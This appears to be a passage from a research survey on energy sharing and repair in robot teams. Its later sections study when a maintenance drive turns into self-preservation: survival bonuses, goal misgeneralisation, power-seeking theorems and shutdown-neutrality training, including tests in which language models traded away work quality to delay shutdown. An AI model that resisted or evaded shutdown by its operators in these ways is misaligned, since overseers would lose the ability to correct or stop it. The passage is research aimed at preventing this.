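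The running example shows why the charger's battery capacity matters. A charger with the same 40-unit battery as the worker would use 24 units on the 24-minute round trip and could deliver 16. A worker that makes the trip itself also has 16 units left for work, so adding the charger would gain the team nothing. A charger with an 80-unit battery could deliver 56 units, provided the larger battery didn't increase the energy it needs to move.

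Giving a teammate only part of the energy it needs may achieve little. As Miyauchi and colleagues increased the share of energy lost in transfer, the team generally did less work, but it did more at a 50 per cent loss than at 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, a charger had only enough energy to serve one worker and then went straight home. At 40 per cent, it had some energy left over, so it started charging another worker but had to stop before finishing.

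### Passing charge from robot to robot

Ants and some other insects share food they have already eaten, which biologists call *trophallaxis*. Roboticists use the same word for robots sharing charge. Sharing charge between batteries is slow. Liu, Deferme and colleagues report in *CapBot* that one earlier type of robot needed over two hours to give a teammate enough charge to run for 30 minutes. Their robot, the CapBot, stores energy in supercapacitors, which charge and discharge very quickly. It runs for 51 minutes at top speed, recharges fully in 16 seconds and shares charge by touching bumpers with another CapBot.

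When two CapBots connect, charge flows from the one with the higher voltage to the other until the voltages are equal. The energy in a capacitor is proportional to the square of its voltage. If a full robot connects to an empty one, both end up at half the full voltage, and so each has a quarter of a full charge. The giver has lost three quarters and the receiver has gained one, so only a third of what the giver lost has arrived. In general, if the voltages are $V_1$ and $V_2$ at the start, the share that arrives is

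$$\frac{V_1+3V_2}{3V_1+V_2}.$$

The share is smallest when the receiver is empty. Liu and colleagues measured how much running time at top speed changed hands.

| Giver | Receiver | Giver loses | Receiver gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Empty | 36 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Full | Half voltage | 22 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Half voltage | Empty | 9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The first measurement matches the formula. In the last, even less than a third of the transferred energy was usable, probably because a CapBot can't run reliably below 0.6 volts and most of the energy went into raising the receiver above that voltage.

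If both robots do the same work and there is no charger nearby, the team loses 24 minutes of work by reviving an empty CapBot. But if the revived robot can reach a charger within 12 minutes, it will be full 16 seconds after it arrives. The donor then gives up 36 minutes of work, and the team gains a robot that can keep working indefinitely. The same transfer can therefore pass or fail the test depending on where the charger is. Helping a teammate before it is completely empty also takes less energy.

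CapBots have yet to demonstrate direct charging between robots in a working team. In *Energy Replenishment Strategies for Robot Swarms*, Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues had a CapBot drive itself through a charging station, but they left charging between robots to future work.

Sharing energy is most useful when the team needs every member to continue. In *Social Behavior Based Collaborative Self-Organization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Mina simulated robot convoys modelled on emperor penguins, which huddle for warmth and take turns in the middle. The robots in the middle of a convoy used the least energy. By rotating positions and passing charge to their neighbours, the robots travelled over four times as far without any of them failing. A convoy that must stay together can go only as far as its weakest member, so charge is more useful to that robot than to the others, and transferring it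 can help the team even if some is lost on the way.

### Replacing a teammate's broken parts

A robot can recharge itself but usually can't replace its own broken wheel. In *Towards a team of robots with reconfiguration and repair capabilities*, Bererton and Khosla (2001) built a remote-controlled robot that could remove and replace modules on a similar robot. *A Robot Capable of Autonomous Robotic Team Repair* aims to do this without a human operator. It defines a fault as any condition that prevents a robot from completing its assigned task, which includes a flat battery or the wrong tool as well as damage.

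Robots most need teammates to repair them in places where people can't go. Shi (2021), in *Theory of Self-maintaining Robots*, points out that robots sent into nuclear plants are normally abandoned there because contamination makes them dangerous for people to repair, though often only one part has failed. Shi proposes teams whose members diagnose and replace each other's modules, with software that assigns repairs like any other task.

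Whether repair is worthwhile depends on what else the team could do. Bererton and Khosla (2002), in *An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots*, modelled the gain in productivity from repair and found that the ability to repair was unlikely to be worth having in some situations. *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* found that, for a simple mission and with reasonable assumptions about costs, bringing spare parts for robots that could repair each other was better than bringing spare robots that couldn't be repaired.

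Spare robots can also make a repair less valuable. Suppose a broken robot could do 120 points' worth of work once fixed, but fixing it would make the helper miss 30 points' worth of its own work and use up a module worth 20. The repair is worthwhile if no other robot can do the work. If an idle spare could do 90 points' worth of it, the team would gain only 30 points from the repair and lose 50.

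Repair can also hold up teammates that aren't involved in it. Peck (2021) notes that in earlier work on modular robots, which join together into a larger body, the whole group stopped its task during a repair. *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* (2026) describes a way for modules to repair a damaged structure without a central planner, each using only what it can sense nearby and information from its neighbours. The modules first reconnect the broken pieces and then restore the overall shape. The paper's simulations covered structures of up to 160 modules, with 10 to 30 per cent of them damaged.

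### How helping evolved in simulated robots

A designer can program a robot to apply the test for help, but robots can also evolve to help each other. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) put groups of eight simulated robots in an arena with eight food items, which they had to push to a white wall. A network with 33 connection weights controlled each robot. Two of its outputs set the wheel speeds, and the third determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or split it equally among the other seven.

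The researchers set the exact cost $c$ and benefit $b$ of sharing by changing the two rewards. Such control is almost impossible with animals. They controlled relatedness by varying the number of clones in each group. They tested five levels of relatedness with each of five cost-to-benefit ratios. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 200 groups for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genes depended on its own score, which included what others had shared with it.

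In the first generation, when the connection weights were random, the robots shared about half their items. In every combination, sharing then became the norm if $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and almost disappeared if $r$ was smaller. When the two were equal, robots still shared about half their items on average, with large differences between populations, as expected if sharing made no difference to a robot's success. The agreement with Hamilton's rule is impressive because many mutations had large effects or interacted with one another, and theorists had doubted that such a simple rule would hold under those conditions.

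The result means that selection can work against the team objective during training. In a group of clones, $r$ is 1, so sharing evolves whenever the group gains more than the sharer loses. If $r$ is 0.25, the gain has to be more than four times the sharer's loss, so the robots will keep rewards that would have done more good if shared. If unrelated robots compete on their individual scores, even help that takes very little from the helper dies out.

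Other experiments found the same contrast. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with clones often helped their partners, while robots paired with strangers actively avoided helping, doing it less often than they would have by chance. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment by Waibel, Floreano and Keller in which one robot could push a small token, but large tokens needed several robots. Related robots worked together on the large tokens, even though this lowered their own scores, while unrelated robots kept to the small ones.

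The robots in the sharing experiment couldn't tell whether a teammate needed help. Their sensors detected only nearby objects and the colour of the walls, and each gift went to all seven teammates equally. A robot that gives away charge has to be more selective about which teammates it helps.

### Seeing a need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested whether seeing a teammate's energy level is enough to make an agent help it. Their learning agents' only reward was Keramati and Gutkin's drive reduction. The simplest experiment copied a study in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, had food, while the other, the Partner, had none and could only wait.

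Each agent's energy was either high or low. At every step, an agent's energy had a one in ten chance of dropping from high to low, and it then stayed low until the agent ate. The Possessor could eat or pass food to the Partner. If either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row, the episode ended.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One knew and cared only about its own energy. Another could also see the Partner's. A third couldn't see it, but the Partner's drive was part of its own:

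$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}} .$$

The last version had both the information and the coupled drive.

Only the two versions with the coupled drive learned to share. Without that drive, the Possessor that could see the Partner's need behaved much like the one that couldn't. It rarely passed food, and the episodes soon ended. This makes sense, because passing food always left the Possessor at greater risk of low energy than eating did. Seeing that the Partner was hungry gave it no reason to share, and its reward included no penalty for the end of the episode.

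Once the Possessor had a coupled drive, seeing the Partner's energy did change how it shared food. When it couldn't see that energy, it passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed any. When it could, it passed food mostly when the Partner was low. A robot that shares charge without knowing its teammates' levels would likewise waste much of what it gives.

The result held in two larger environments. In the first, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the Partner at the other end. In the second, both agents could move around a field and feed each other. If an agent's energy fell too low, or if it had an accident, which could happen at any time, it couldn't move until its partner fed it. Agents with a coupled drive learned to collect food and bring it to an immobile partner, while agents without one let their partners starve.

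Real robots don't always know their teammates' internal state. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, rather like a facial expression. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's. In the row of squares, a Possessor with a coupled drive kept both agents alive for about 2,800 steps if it had learned to read expressions and about 1,200 if it hadn't. Without the coupled drive, the agents lasted 300 to 370 steps whether or not the Possessor had learned to read expressions.

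The method assumes that both agents express their energy levels in the same way. In a mixed team, a robot might misread a teammate with a different battery. Robots could more simply broadcast their charge, as many already do.

For a team with a task, the coupled drive has the same fault as the drive it extends: it rewards full batteries whether or not the team needs the charge. None of these agents had any work besides staying alive. A robot with such a drive would give charge to a teammate that had finished its last job, which would not benefit the team. The weight of 0.5 is also unrelated to the team's interests, since it makes a teammate's need count half as much as the robot's own even if the teammate's work is worth ten times more.

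### Language-model agents that kept each other running

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, studied help among five agents built on language models. Each had a store of energy and paid for every token it generated:

$$C=0.015\,T\sqrt{S},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $S$ the size of the model in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9.

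A run lasted up to 30 simulated days. Each day, the agents recommended actions to one another, and then each chose to attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs were multiple-choice questions, and a correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. If several agents solved the same job, they split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy shut down, and only a donation could revive it.

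The prompts told all agents to survive. In half the runs, they also told each agent to maximize its own energy, and in the other half to maximize the total energy of all five. The table shows the averages over five runs for each goal.

| Agent and model size | Actions spent donating, group goal | Runs in which it shut down, selfish / group goal | Days active, selfish / group goal | Energy earned per unit spent, selfish / group goal |
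|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size 4) | 29% | 0% / 40% | 30.0 / 23.8 | 1.39 / 0.71 |
| 2 (size 4) | 3% | 0% / 0% | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1.13 / 0.91 |
| 3 (size 4) | 9% | 0% / 20% | 30.0 / 28.8 | 1.42 / 0.86 |
| 4 (size 8) | 13% | 100% / 100% | 14.0 / 19.2 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| 5 (size 9) | 0% | 100% / 100% | 5.2 / 10.4 | 0.38 / 0.36 |

Agents donated no energy under the selfish goal but donated a lot under the group goal, almost all of it to agents 4 and 5, the two largest models. Those two stayed active for longer, but agents 1 and 3, which had never shut down before, sometimes did. No agent earned as much energy as it spent.

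The donations fail the test for help. Agent 5 earned about 36 units for every 100 it spent, so giving it 100 units left the group with about 64 fewer. The giver also lost its turn to attempt a job that day, and in the selfish runs agent 1 earned about 176 units a day from jobs. The group's total would have been higher if the agents had left the two largest models off.

The givers' efficiency may have fallen partly because donated energy appears to count as spent, even though it stays in the group. Job earnings avoid this problem. Multiplying the averages for days active, energy spent per day and energy earned per unit spent gives roughly 18,000 units earned per run with the selfish goal and 14,000 with the group goal. Agents trying to maximize the group's energy therefore seem to have earned less for it than agents that looked after themselves. Donations don't fully explain this, since Agent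 2, for example, also attempted more hard jobs with the group goal and often failed them.

Hansen and colleagues then removed the extra energy charge for larger models. All five agents now earned more energy than they spent, and none shut down or donated, whichever goal they had. Agents therefore seem to have donated only to rescue others. They had little other reason to donate, since moving energy between two active agents doesn't change the total. Unfortunately, they donated only in conditions where the agents they rescued were mostly poor earners.

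There were only five runs, and their results varied a lot. Agent 1 also donated most in the variants with fewer jobs, without memory and without the daily discussion, so its high donations are less likely to be due to chance. But it ran on the same small model every time, so the pattern may be specific to that model. Larger models might better estimate whether a rescue is worth the energy. The agents could also revive a teammate only by donating their own energy, whereas a real team might have a charger or an operator who could restart the teammate later.

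Using fewer tokens helped the largest models more than donations did. When Hansen and colleagues dropped the daily discussion, which used up tokens, agents 4 and 5 stayed active for 27.2 and 15.6 days with the selfish goal, longer than they had with donations in the original group runs. But without the discussion, agents chose the same job as a teammate much more often and had to split the reward.

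## When does a built-in maintenance drive become unwanted self-preservation?

The agents in the Energy Society spent energy to keep two teammates running, although the group would have had more energy without them. A robot can make the same mistake by keeping itself running when its team would do better without it. This is hard to spot while the team has work for the robot, because it behaves the same whether it recharges for the team's sake or its own.

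Two checks can distinguish a useful maintenance drive from unwanted self-preservation. In an *idle check*, the team has no further use for the robot. Suppose the robot has just finished its last job, and a teammate with 120 points' worth of work left is waiting for the only charger. If the robot charges first for 16 minutes, the delay loses the team about 18 points, and the robot's full battery gains the team nothing. A robot that serves only the team objective lets its teammate go first. In an *off-switch check*, the operators want to turn the robot off, for example because they have noticed a fault that it can't detect. The robot passes if it doesn't resist the order or try to prevent it.

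A robot with a fixed rule can fail the idle check fairly harmlessly. If it always recharges at 20 per cent, it will drive to the charger even with no work left, but the rule gives it no way to avoid an operator. An agent that plans or learns can find ways to do so. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot learns to stay indoors because people interrupt it outside. Testers can check how an agent responds to an order to stop without a real emergency. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes inserting shutdown requests into recorded runs of agents, and a designer could try the same with the logs of a robot's missions.

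A robot may fail these checks because its designers rewarded it for surviving, because it learned the wrong goal in training, or simply because it has to stay on to do its work.

### Rewards for staying on

Designers sometimes deliberately make survival an end in itself for an agent. In reinforcement learning, they usually do this with a *survival bonus*, a small reward for every step the agent keeps going. For example, the bonus can help a simulated walking robot learn not to fall over.

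At a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a bonus of 1 point a minute forever adds up to $1/(1-0.99)=100$ points, as much as the joint task is worth in the running example. Suppose the robot with 15 units of charge and later work worth 80 points receives this bonus. If it finishes the task, it gets 100 points for that and 14 in bonuses before its battery runs flat. If it leaves to recharge, it gets 80 points for its later work and 100 in bonuses, so it leaves and the team loses 20 points. Even a bonus of a quarter of a point a minute would make it leave. At 1 point a minute, the robot also has a reason to fail both checks, because it would lose 100 points by being off even if no work remained.

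A designer can add such a bonus by accident. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found one in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert. In a common version, the agent's reward for the step is $-\log(1-D)$, which increases as its behaviour looks more like the expert's. This reward is never negative, and the software usually gives no reward after an episode ends. The agent therefore has an incentive to prolong the episode, however well or badly it imitates the expert.

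In the paper's smallest example, the expert moves from a start to a middle point and then to a goal. An agent could instead return from the middle to the start once, then repeat the first step and continue to the goal. The discriminator assigns no reward to turning back, because the expert never does so, but it assigns about 0.30 to the first step each time and about 0.48 to the last. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent earns a total of 1.06 with the detour and 0.77 by the direct route.

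Kostrikov and colleagues saw large effects in bigger simulations. In one, the agent controlled the Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to stay upright as it moves. The agent had no demonstrations to copy, and the discriminator had learned nothing and gave the same reward for every step, but the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. The same form of reward failed completely with a robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even though the arm had 600 human demonstrations.

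Rewards that are always negative have the opposite effect, since an agent that loses points at every step does best by ending the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias, and argues for reward functions that can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that allowing both signs isn't always enough. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to finish early. They therefore also learned a reward for the state after the episode ends, based on whether the expert would have ended it there. A robot's designer can do something similar by explicitly setting a reward for being off, instead of leaving it at zero while every minute of operation earns points.

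These agents worked alone in simulation and had no operator to resist. The experiments are good evidence that a survival bonus can distort how an agent does its task, but they don't show what an agent would do to keep receiving the bonus.

### When charge and success always go together

A robot may also come to value being charged as an end in itself, even if nobody has rewarded it for charging. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that remain competent in new surroundings but pursue the wrong goal. This *goal misgeneralisation* can happen when something else coincided with the reward throughout training, so an agent could do well by pursuing either.

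One experiment by Langosco and colleagues closely resembles charging. An agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory at the top of the screen. Keys had only instrumental value, but the agent behaved as if they had terminal value. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned this goal partly because it came across keys more often than it opened chests.

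If a robot always had more work to do after charging during training, it may have learned to serve the team or to stay charged, and we can't tell which from its training results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels of the keys-and-chests game by whether they distinguish similar goals. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish an agent that values only chests from one that also values keys, but most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests do distinguish them. The table shows which situations would distinguish the two possible goals for the robot with 15 units.

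| Situation | Robot that learned to serve the team | Robot that learned to stay charged |
|---|---|---|
| Joint task, later work worth 120 points | Leaves for the charger | Leaves for the charger |
| Joint task, later work worth 80 points | Finishes the task | Leaves for the charger |
| Joint task, no later work | Finishes the task | Leaves for the charger |
| No work left, teammate waiting to charge | Lets the teammate go first | Plugs in first |

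If every training episode is like the top row, both robots earn the same reward, and more training of that kind won't distinguish them, but a few episodes of the other kinds might. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end and generally ignored coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

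A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. Their agent learned to head for the corner where the cheese had always been, and it kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area during training. It is therefore sensible to include final shifts and switch-offs in a robot's training, and still to run both checks afterwards.

Inspecting the robot's value estimates can't replace these checks. In CoinRun, the network that estimated values and the network that chose actions learned different wrong goals. The value network gave its highest estimates to places next to the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the action network took the agent straight through it in all 114 cases.

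None of these agents had a battery. Dulberg and colleagues' agents, and those of Yoshida and Man, did have maintenance drives, but they had no separate task that could end and no operator who wanted to switch them off. A direct test would train robots in a setting where charging always led to more work, then take the work away or order the robots to switch off. Without such a test, the case that maintenance drives can misgeneralise rests on the analogy with keys.

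### A reason to stay on from the task alone

A robot with no maintenance drive can still fail the off-switch check. Suppose its only reward is the team's total, it expects to do later work worth 120 points, and its operators want to switch it off for good. If preventing this takes 5 points' worth of effort, the robot gains 115 points by doing so. It would still pass the idle check, because with no work left it would gain nothing by staying on.

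Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with many different goals would have such a reason to protect themselves. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea, known as *instrumental convergence*, its usual form. Some things, such as staying in operation, help achieve many different final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Alexander Turner and colleagues supported it with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises their model. In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and the off state leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often the agent's best policy avoids the off state.

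Suppose a robot can either switch off for good or stay on and move to any of three places, where it then remains. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points per step can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, a robot that cares enough about the future does best to stay on. The general theorem covers cases where the futures open to an agent after one choice include a relabelled copy of those open after another. Broadly, at least as many ways of assigning the rewards then favour the choice that keeps more futures open.

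Turner and colleagues call what the agent keeps *power* and define it as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^{*}(s)-R(s)\big],$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the most discounted reward the agent can get from state $s$ onwards, $R(s)$ is the reward for $s$ itself and $E$ is the average over the possible rewards. In the small case, a robot that is off has a power of 2.5, the average of the four rewards. A robot that is on and can still choose among the three places has 3.75, the average of the best of three.

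### How common would this be?

The theorem assumes that the agent finds the best policy, that being off is a single state the agent can't leave, and that every shuffle of the rewards counts equally. Thorstad challenges the last two assumptions by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the small case, four such states would outnumber the three places where the robot stays on, so the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in four sevenths of the shuffles. By the same counting argument, most agents would now go there. Either this is an easy way to make agents stop, or a capable agent would recognise that the states in Dreamland are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

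Thorstad also objects that shuffled rewards reveal little about an agent that has learned particular values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but having more crimes to choose from doesn't make that person more likely to commit one. Designers likewise don't pick a robot's reward at random. Another criticism is that Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown but only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The missing proof matters in debates about human extinction, but it matters less here because avoiding shutdown is already the failure in question.

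These objections weaken the claim that most possible agents would resist. The robot that expects 120 points still has a reason to resist, because that reason follows from its own reward and doesn't depend on how many other agents would do the same. But the objections show that the rest of the robot's objective matters. As Thorstad points out, money is useful for most people's goals, yet few would rob a bank, because they care about other things too. A robot whose objective also includes following its operators' orders may have more to lose by resisting than by switching off.

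Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the counting approach to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and then put it in a new situation where it can shut down or move to states it can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, any reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that doesn't by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of these states. Nine such states allow nine different swaps, so the chance that the agent accepts shutdown is at most one in ten.

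*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained agents apply what they have learned to similar situations. Langosco and colleagues' results don't fully support either view. Their agents did carry over a goal from training, but it was often the wrong goal, and it was one that had coincided with the reward rather than a random one. Whether a robot will accept an order to switch off therefore depends heavily on what its training included.

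### Do bounded needs lower the stakes?

A fully charged robot has no use for more charge. Some researchers think this principle could make agents safer generally. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues that an agent whose goals have a target range has less reason to take extreme actions than one that always seeks more. Having several such needs also helps, since too much food doesn't make up for too little water. Once all its needs are within range, the agent can rest.

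Pihlakas built eight main benchmarks around this idea and related ones, each set in a small grid. In some, an agent has to keep its food level, or both its food and drink levels, within a set range. Others add gold and silver for it to collect, or food that stops growing back if the agent eats it too fast. In the sharing benchmark, two agents depend on one food tile where only one can eat at a time, and each scores points when it lets the other eat.

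The table compares random actions, the best of nine neural-network agents, the language model GPT-4o-mini and a set of hand-written rules. The agents had not seen the test maps before.

| Benchmark | Random | Best trained network | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food within range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
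| Keep food and drink within range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Share one food tile | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

The agents learned to eat as much as possible but did no better than chance at staying within a range. Simple rules did well, so the tasks were feasible. Part of the difficulty was coping with new maps. When the map stayed the same, the best network's score rose to −72.9 for food alone and to −3.6 for sharing. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and was tested only once on each benchmark, so its scores are little guide to how current models would behave.

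The benchmarks measure whether agents can meet bounded needs, but not whether such agents are easier to switch off. Pihlakas plans to test that, and also plans a test in which an agent can start helpers that are either well behaved or maximise without limit. The helper test addresses a weakness in the argument, since an agent with modest needs might still use an unrestrained program to meet them.

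Another weakness of a target charge range is that the robot's incentive to stay on or shut down depends on how the designer scores the time after shutdown. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every minute its charge is outside the range, and an empty or switched-off battery counts as outside. Switching the robot off for good then loses it 100 points, exactly as much as under a survival bonus of 1 point a minute. The robot still has a reason to stay on because the range limits how much charge it needs but not how long it must maintain that charge. If the penalties instead stop when the robot is off, it has a reason to seek shutdown whenever it expects to be out of range.

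A bounded need does have some advantages. Once fully charged, the robot has no reason to stay plugged in while a teammate waits. With these numbers, it would also never give up more than 100 points of team reward to stay on, whereas a reward that kept growing with stored energy would put no limit on that sacrifice.

### Changing what the drive protects

Difference rewards, which are based on what a robot adds to the team's result, remove its reason to fail the idle check, because a robot with no work left gets nothing for charging. Difference rewards don't help with the off-switch check, because the more the team needs the robot, the more reward it loses by switching off.

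The robot must therefore take its operators' judgement into account. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that an agent should treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would do harm. Suppose the robot expects to gain 120 points from its later work, but to lose 200 if it has the fault its operators suspect. It should accept the order if it puts the chance of a fault above 37.5 per cent. Thorstad considers this response natural, since people rarely give urgent orders to stop without a reason. But it depends on the robot counting the harm as a loss and treating its operators as reliable, and a faulty sensor may make the robot wrongly confident that it has no fault.

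A designer can also make the drive end when the mission does. A survival bonus of 1 point a minute is worth about 45 points if it stops in an hour, 10 points if it stops in ten minutes and nothing once it has stopped. Dalrymple suggested a broader version in 2022, in which an agent's whole utility function covers only a limited period, so that it prefers to shut down afterwards. This approach works best if the end time is fixed, because a robot whose drive lasts until the team reports its work finished has a reason to delay the report. The approach also helps little during a mission, or on a patrol that never ends.

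Another remedy is to exclude shutdown by an operator from the failures the drive is meant to prevent. The robot would still lose points for running flat in a corridor, but not for obeying an order to switch off. With a survival bonus, this means giving the robot 100 points when an operator switches it off, to replace the bonuses it will miss. It would still have a reason to resist shutdown if it got only 90 points, and a reason to provoke one if it got 110. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work, an agent that heads for shutdown as soon as it can.

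Compensating for the drive also still leaves the robot with a reason to stay on: its 120 points of later work. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed correcting an agent's entire utility function so that staying on and shutting down always have the same expected value. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists this among proposed solutions and notes that most of them are hard to build with machine learning or to test on today's agents.

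### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to avoid the need for this balance. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. A *trajectory* is one possible life of an agent, from start to shutdown. The agent picks whichever of two one-hour lives lets it achieve more, but it chooses at random between a one-hour life and a two-hour life, however much better either becomes.

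This last feature removes the need for an exact balance. If an ordinary agent is indifferent between two options, the slightest improvement to one tips its choice. Thornley's agents instead have incomplete preferences. He compares them to a person who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

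Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent *neutral*, meaning that it won't give anything up to change the chances of different lifetimes. Suppose the robot has a 65 per cent chance of being switched off after 30 minutes with 100 points, and a 35 per cent chance of being switched off after 60 minutes with 220. It can spend some time interfering with its switch, which raises the chance of the longer life to 75 per cent but leaves it with 10 fewer points in either case. Interfering raises its expected total from 142 to 180, so an ordinary agent does it. A neutral agent doesn't, because it would earn fewer points at each length. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it stops.

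To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues have each one repeat the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices. The reward for a run is

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\times\frac{c}{m},$$

where $c$ is the agent's score, $m$ is the best possible score for the length it chose, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $i$ is the number of the run and $a$ is how often the agent has chosen this length before. The constant $\lambda$ is below 1, for example 0.9. If an agent with two lengths to choose from has picked the long one in 8 of its first 10 runs, a perfect score on the next run earns 0.73 for a long life and 1.37 for a short one. Since it can't remember which length it has overused, its best policy is to choose at random and then do the task as well as possible.

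Thornley et al. first tried this on simple agents in grid worlds in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues later tested neural networks that collected coins in unfamiliar grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that agents given ordinary training always chose the same run length in a given grid. Agents trained for neutrality scored about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means an even split between two run lengths. They also collected 74 per cent of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the ordinary agents, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

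The researchers also trained four language models to choose between shorter and longer lives on tasks such as analysing data, then tested whether the models would give something up to stay on. In one prompt, the model could write a script that made late shutdown more likely but lowered the quality of its legal summary regardless of when shutdown came. The script raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a neutral model would not write it. The table shows how often the models chose such actions.

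| Model | Ordinary training | Neutrality training | Ordinary training, small gain | Neutrality training, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Neutrality training lowered the share for every model, even though the training prompts involved no probabilities. Random answering alone doesn't explain the drop, since two of the shares fell below 50 per cent. The models still took the action in nearly all cases where it improved their work. But they were far from neutral: on the main test, all four still gave something up to delay shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. The order in which the prompts listed the options had partly affected the results of an earlier round of tests, so the researchers reran it with the order randomised.

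Thorstad mainly objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. If pressing a button gives an agent time to collect far more coins, an ordinary agent presses it, while a neutral one presses it only half the time. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they measure usefulness only relative to the length the agent chose. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

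The objection is especially serious for a robot with a battery. If running out of power counts as shutdown, recharging delays shutdown, and a neutral robot won't give up any work for that. The designer could instead count a trajectory as ending only when the operators switch the robot off. A robot with an empty battery would then still be partway through its trajectory and doing badly, so it would have a reason to recharge before that happened. This again requires the robot to learn the difference between an empty battery and an order to shut down.

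Other objections concern whether neutrality would last. An agent with incomplete preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and might complete its preferences to prevent this. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. An agent might also create other agents that do resist shutdown. The researchers concede that POST alone doesn't rule this out, but they expect exact copies to be neutral too, and a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing. They have not yet tested whether POST is easier to instil reliably than obedience to operators.

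All these tests used agents working alone. In a team, a robot that is neutral about its own shutdown might still resist a teammate's shutdown, because losing a partner halfway through a joint task lowers the robot's score without changing how long the robot itself runs.

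## Do language-model agents put survival before the task?

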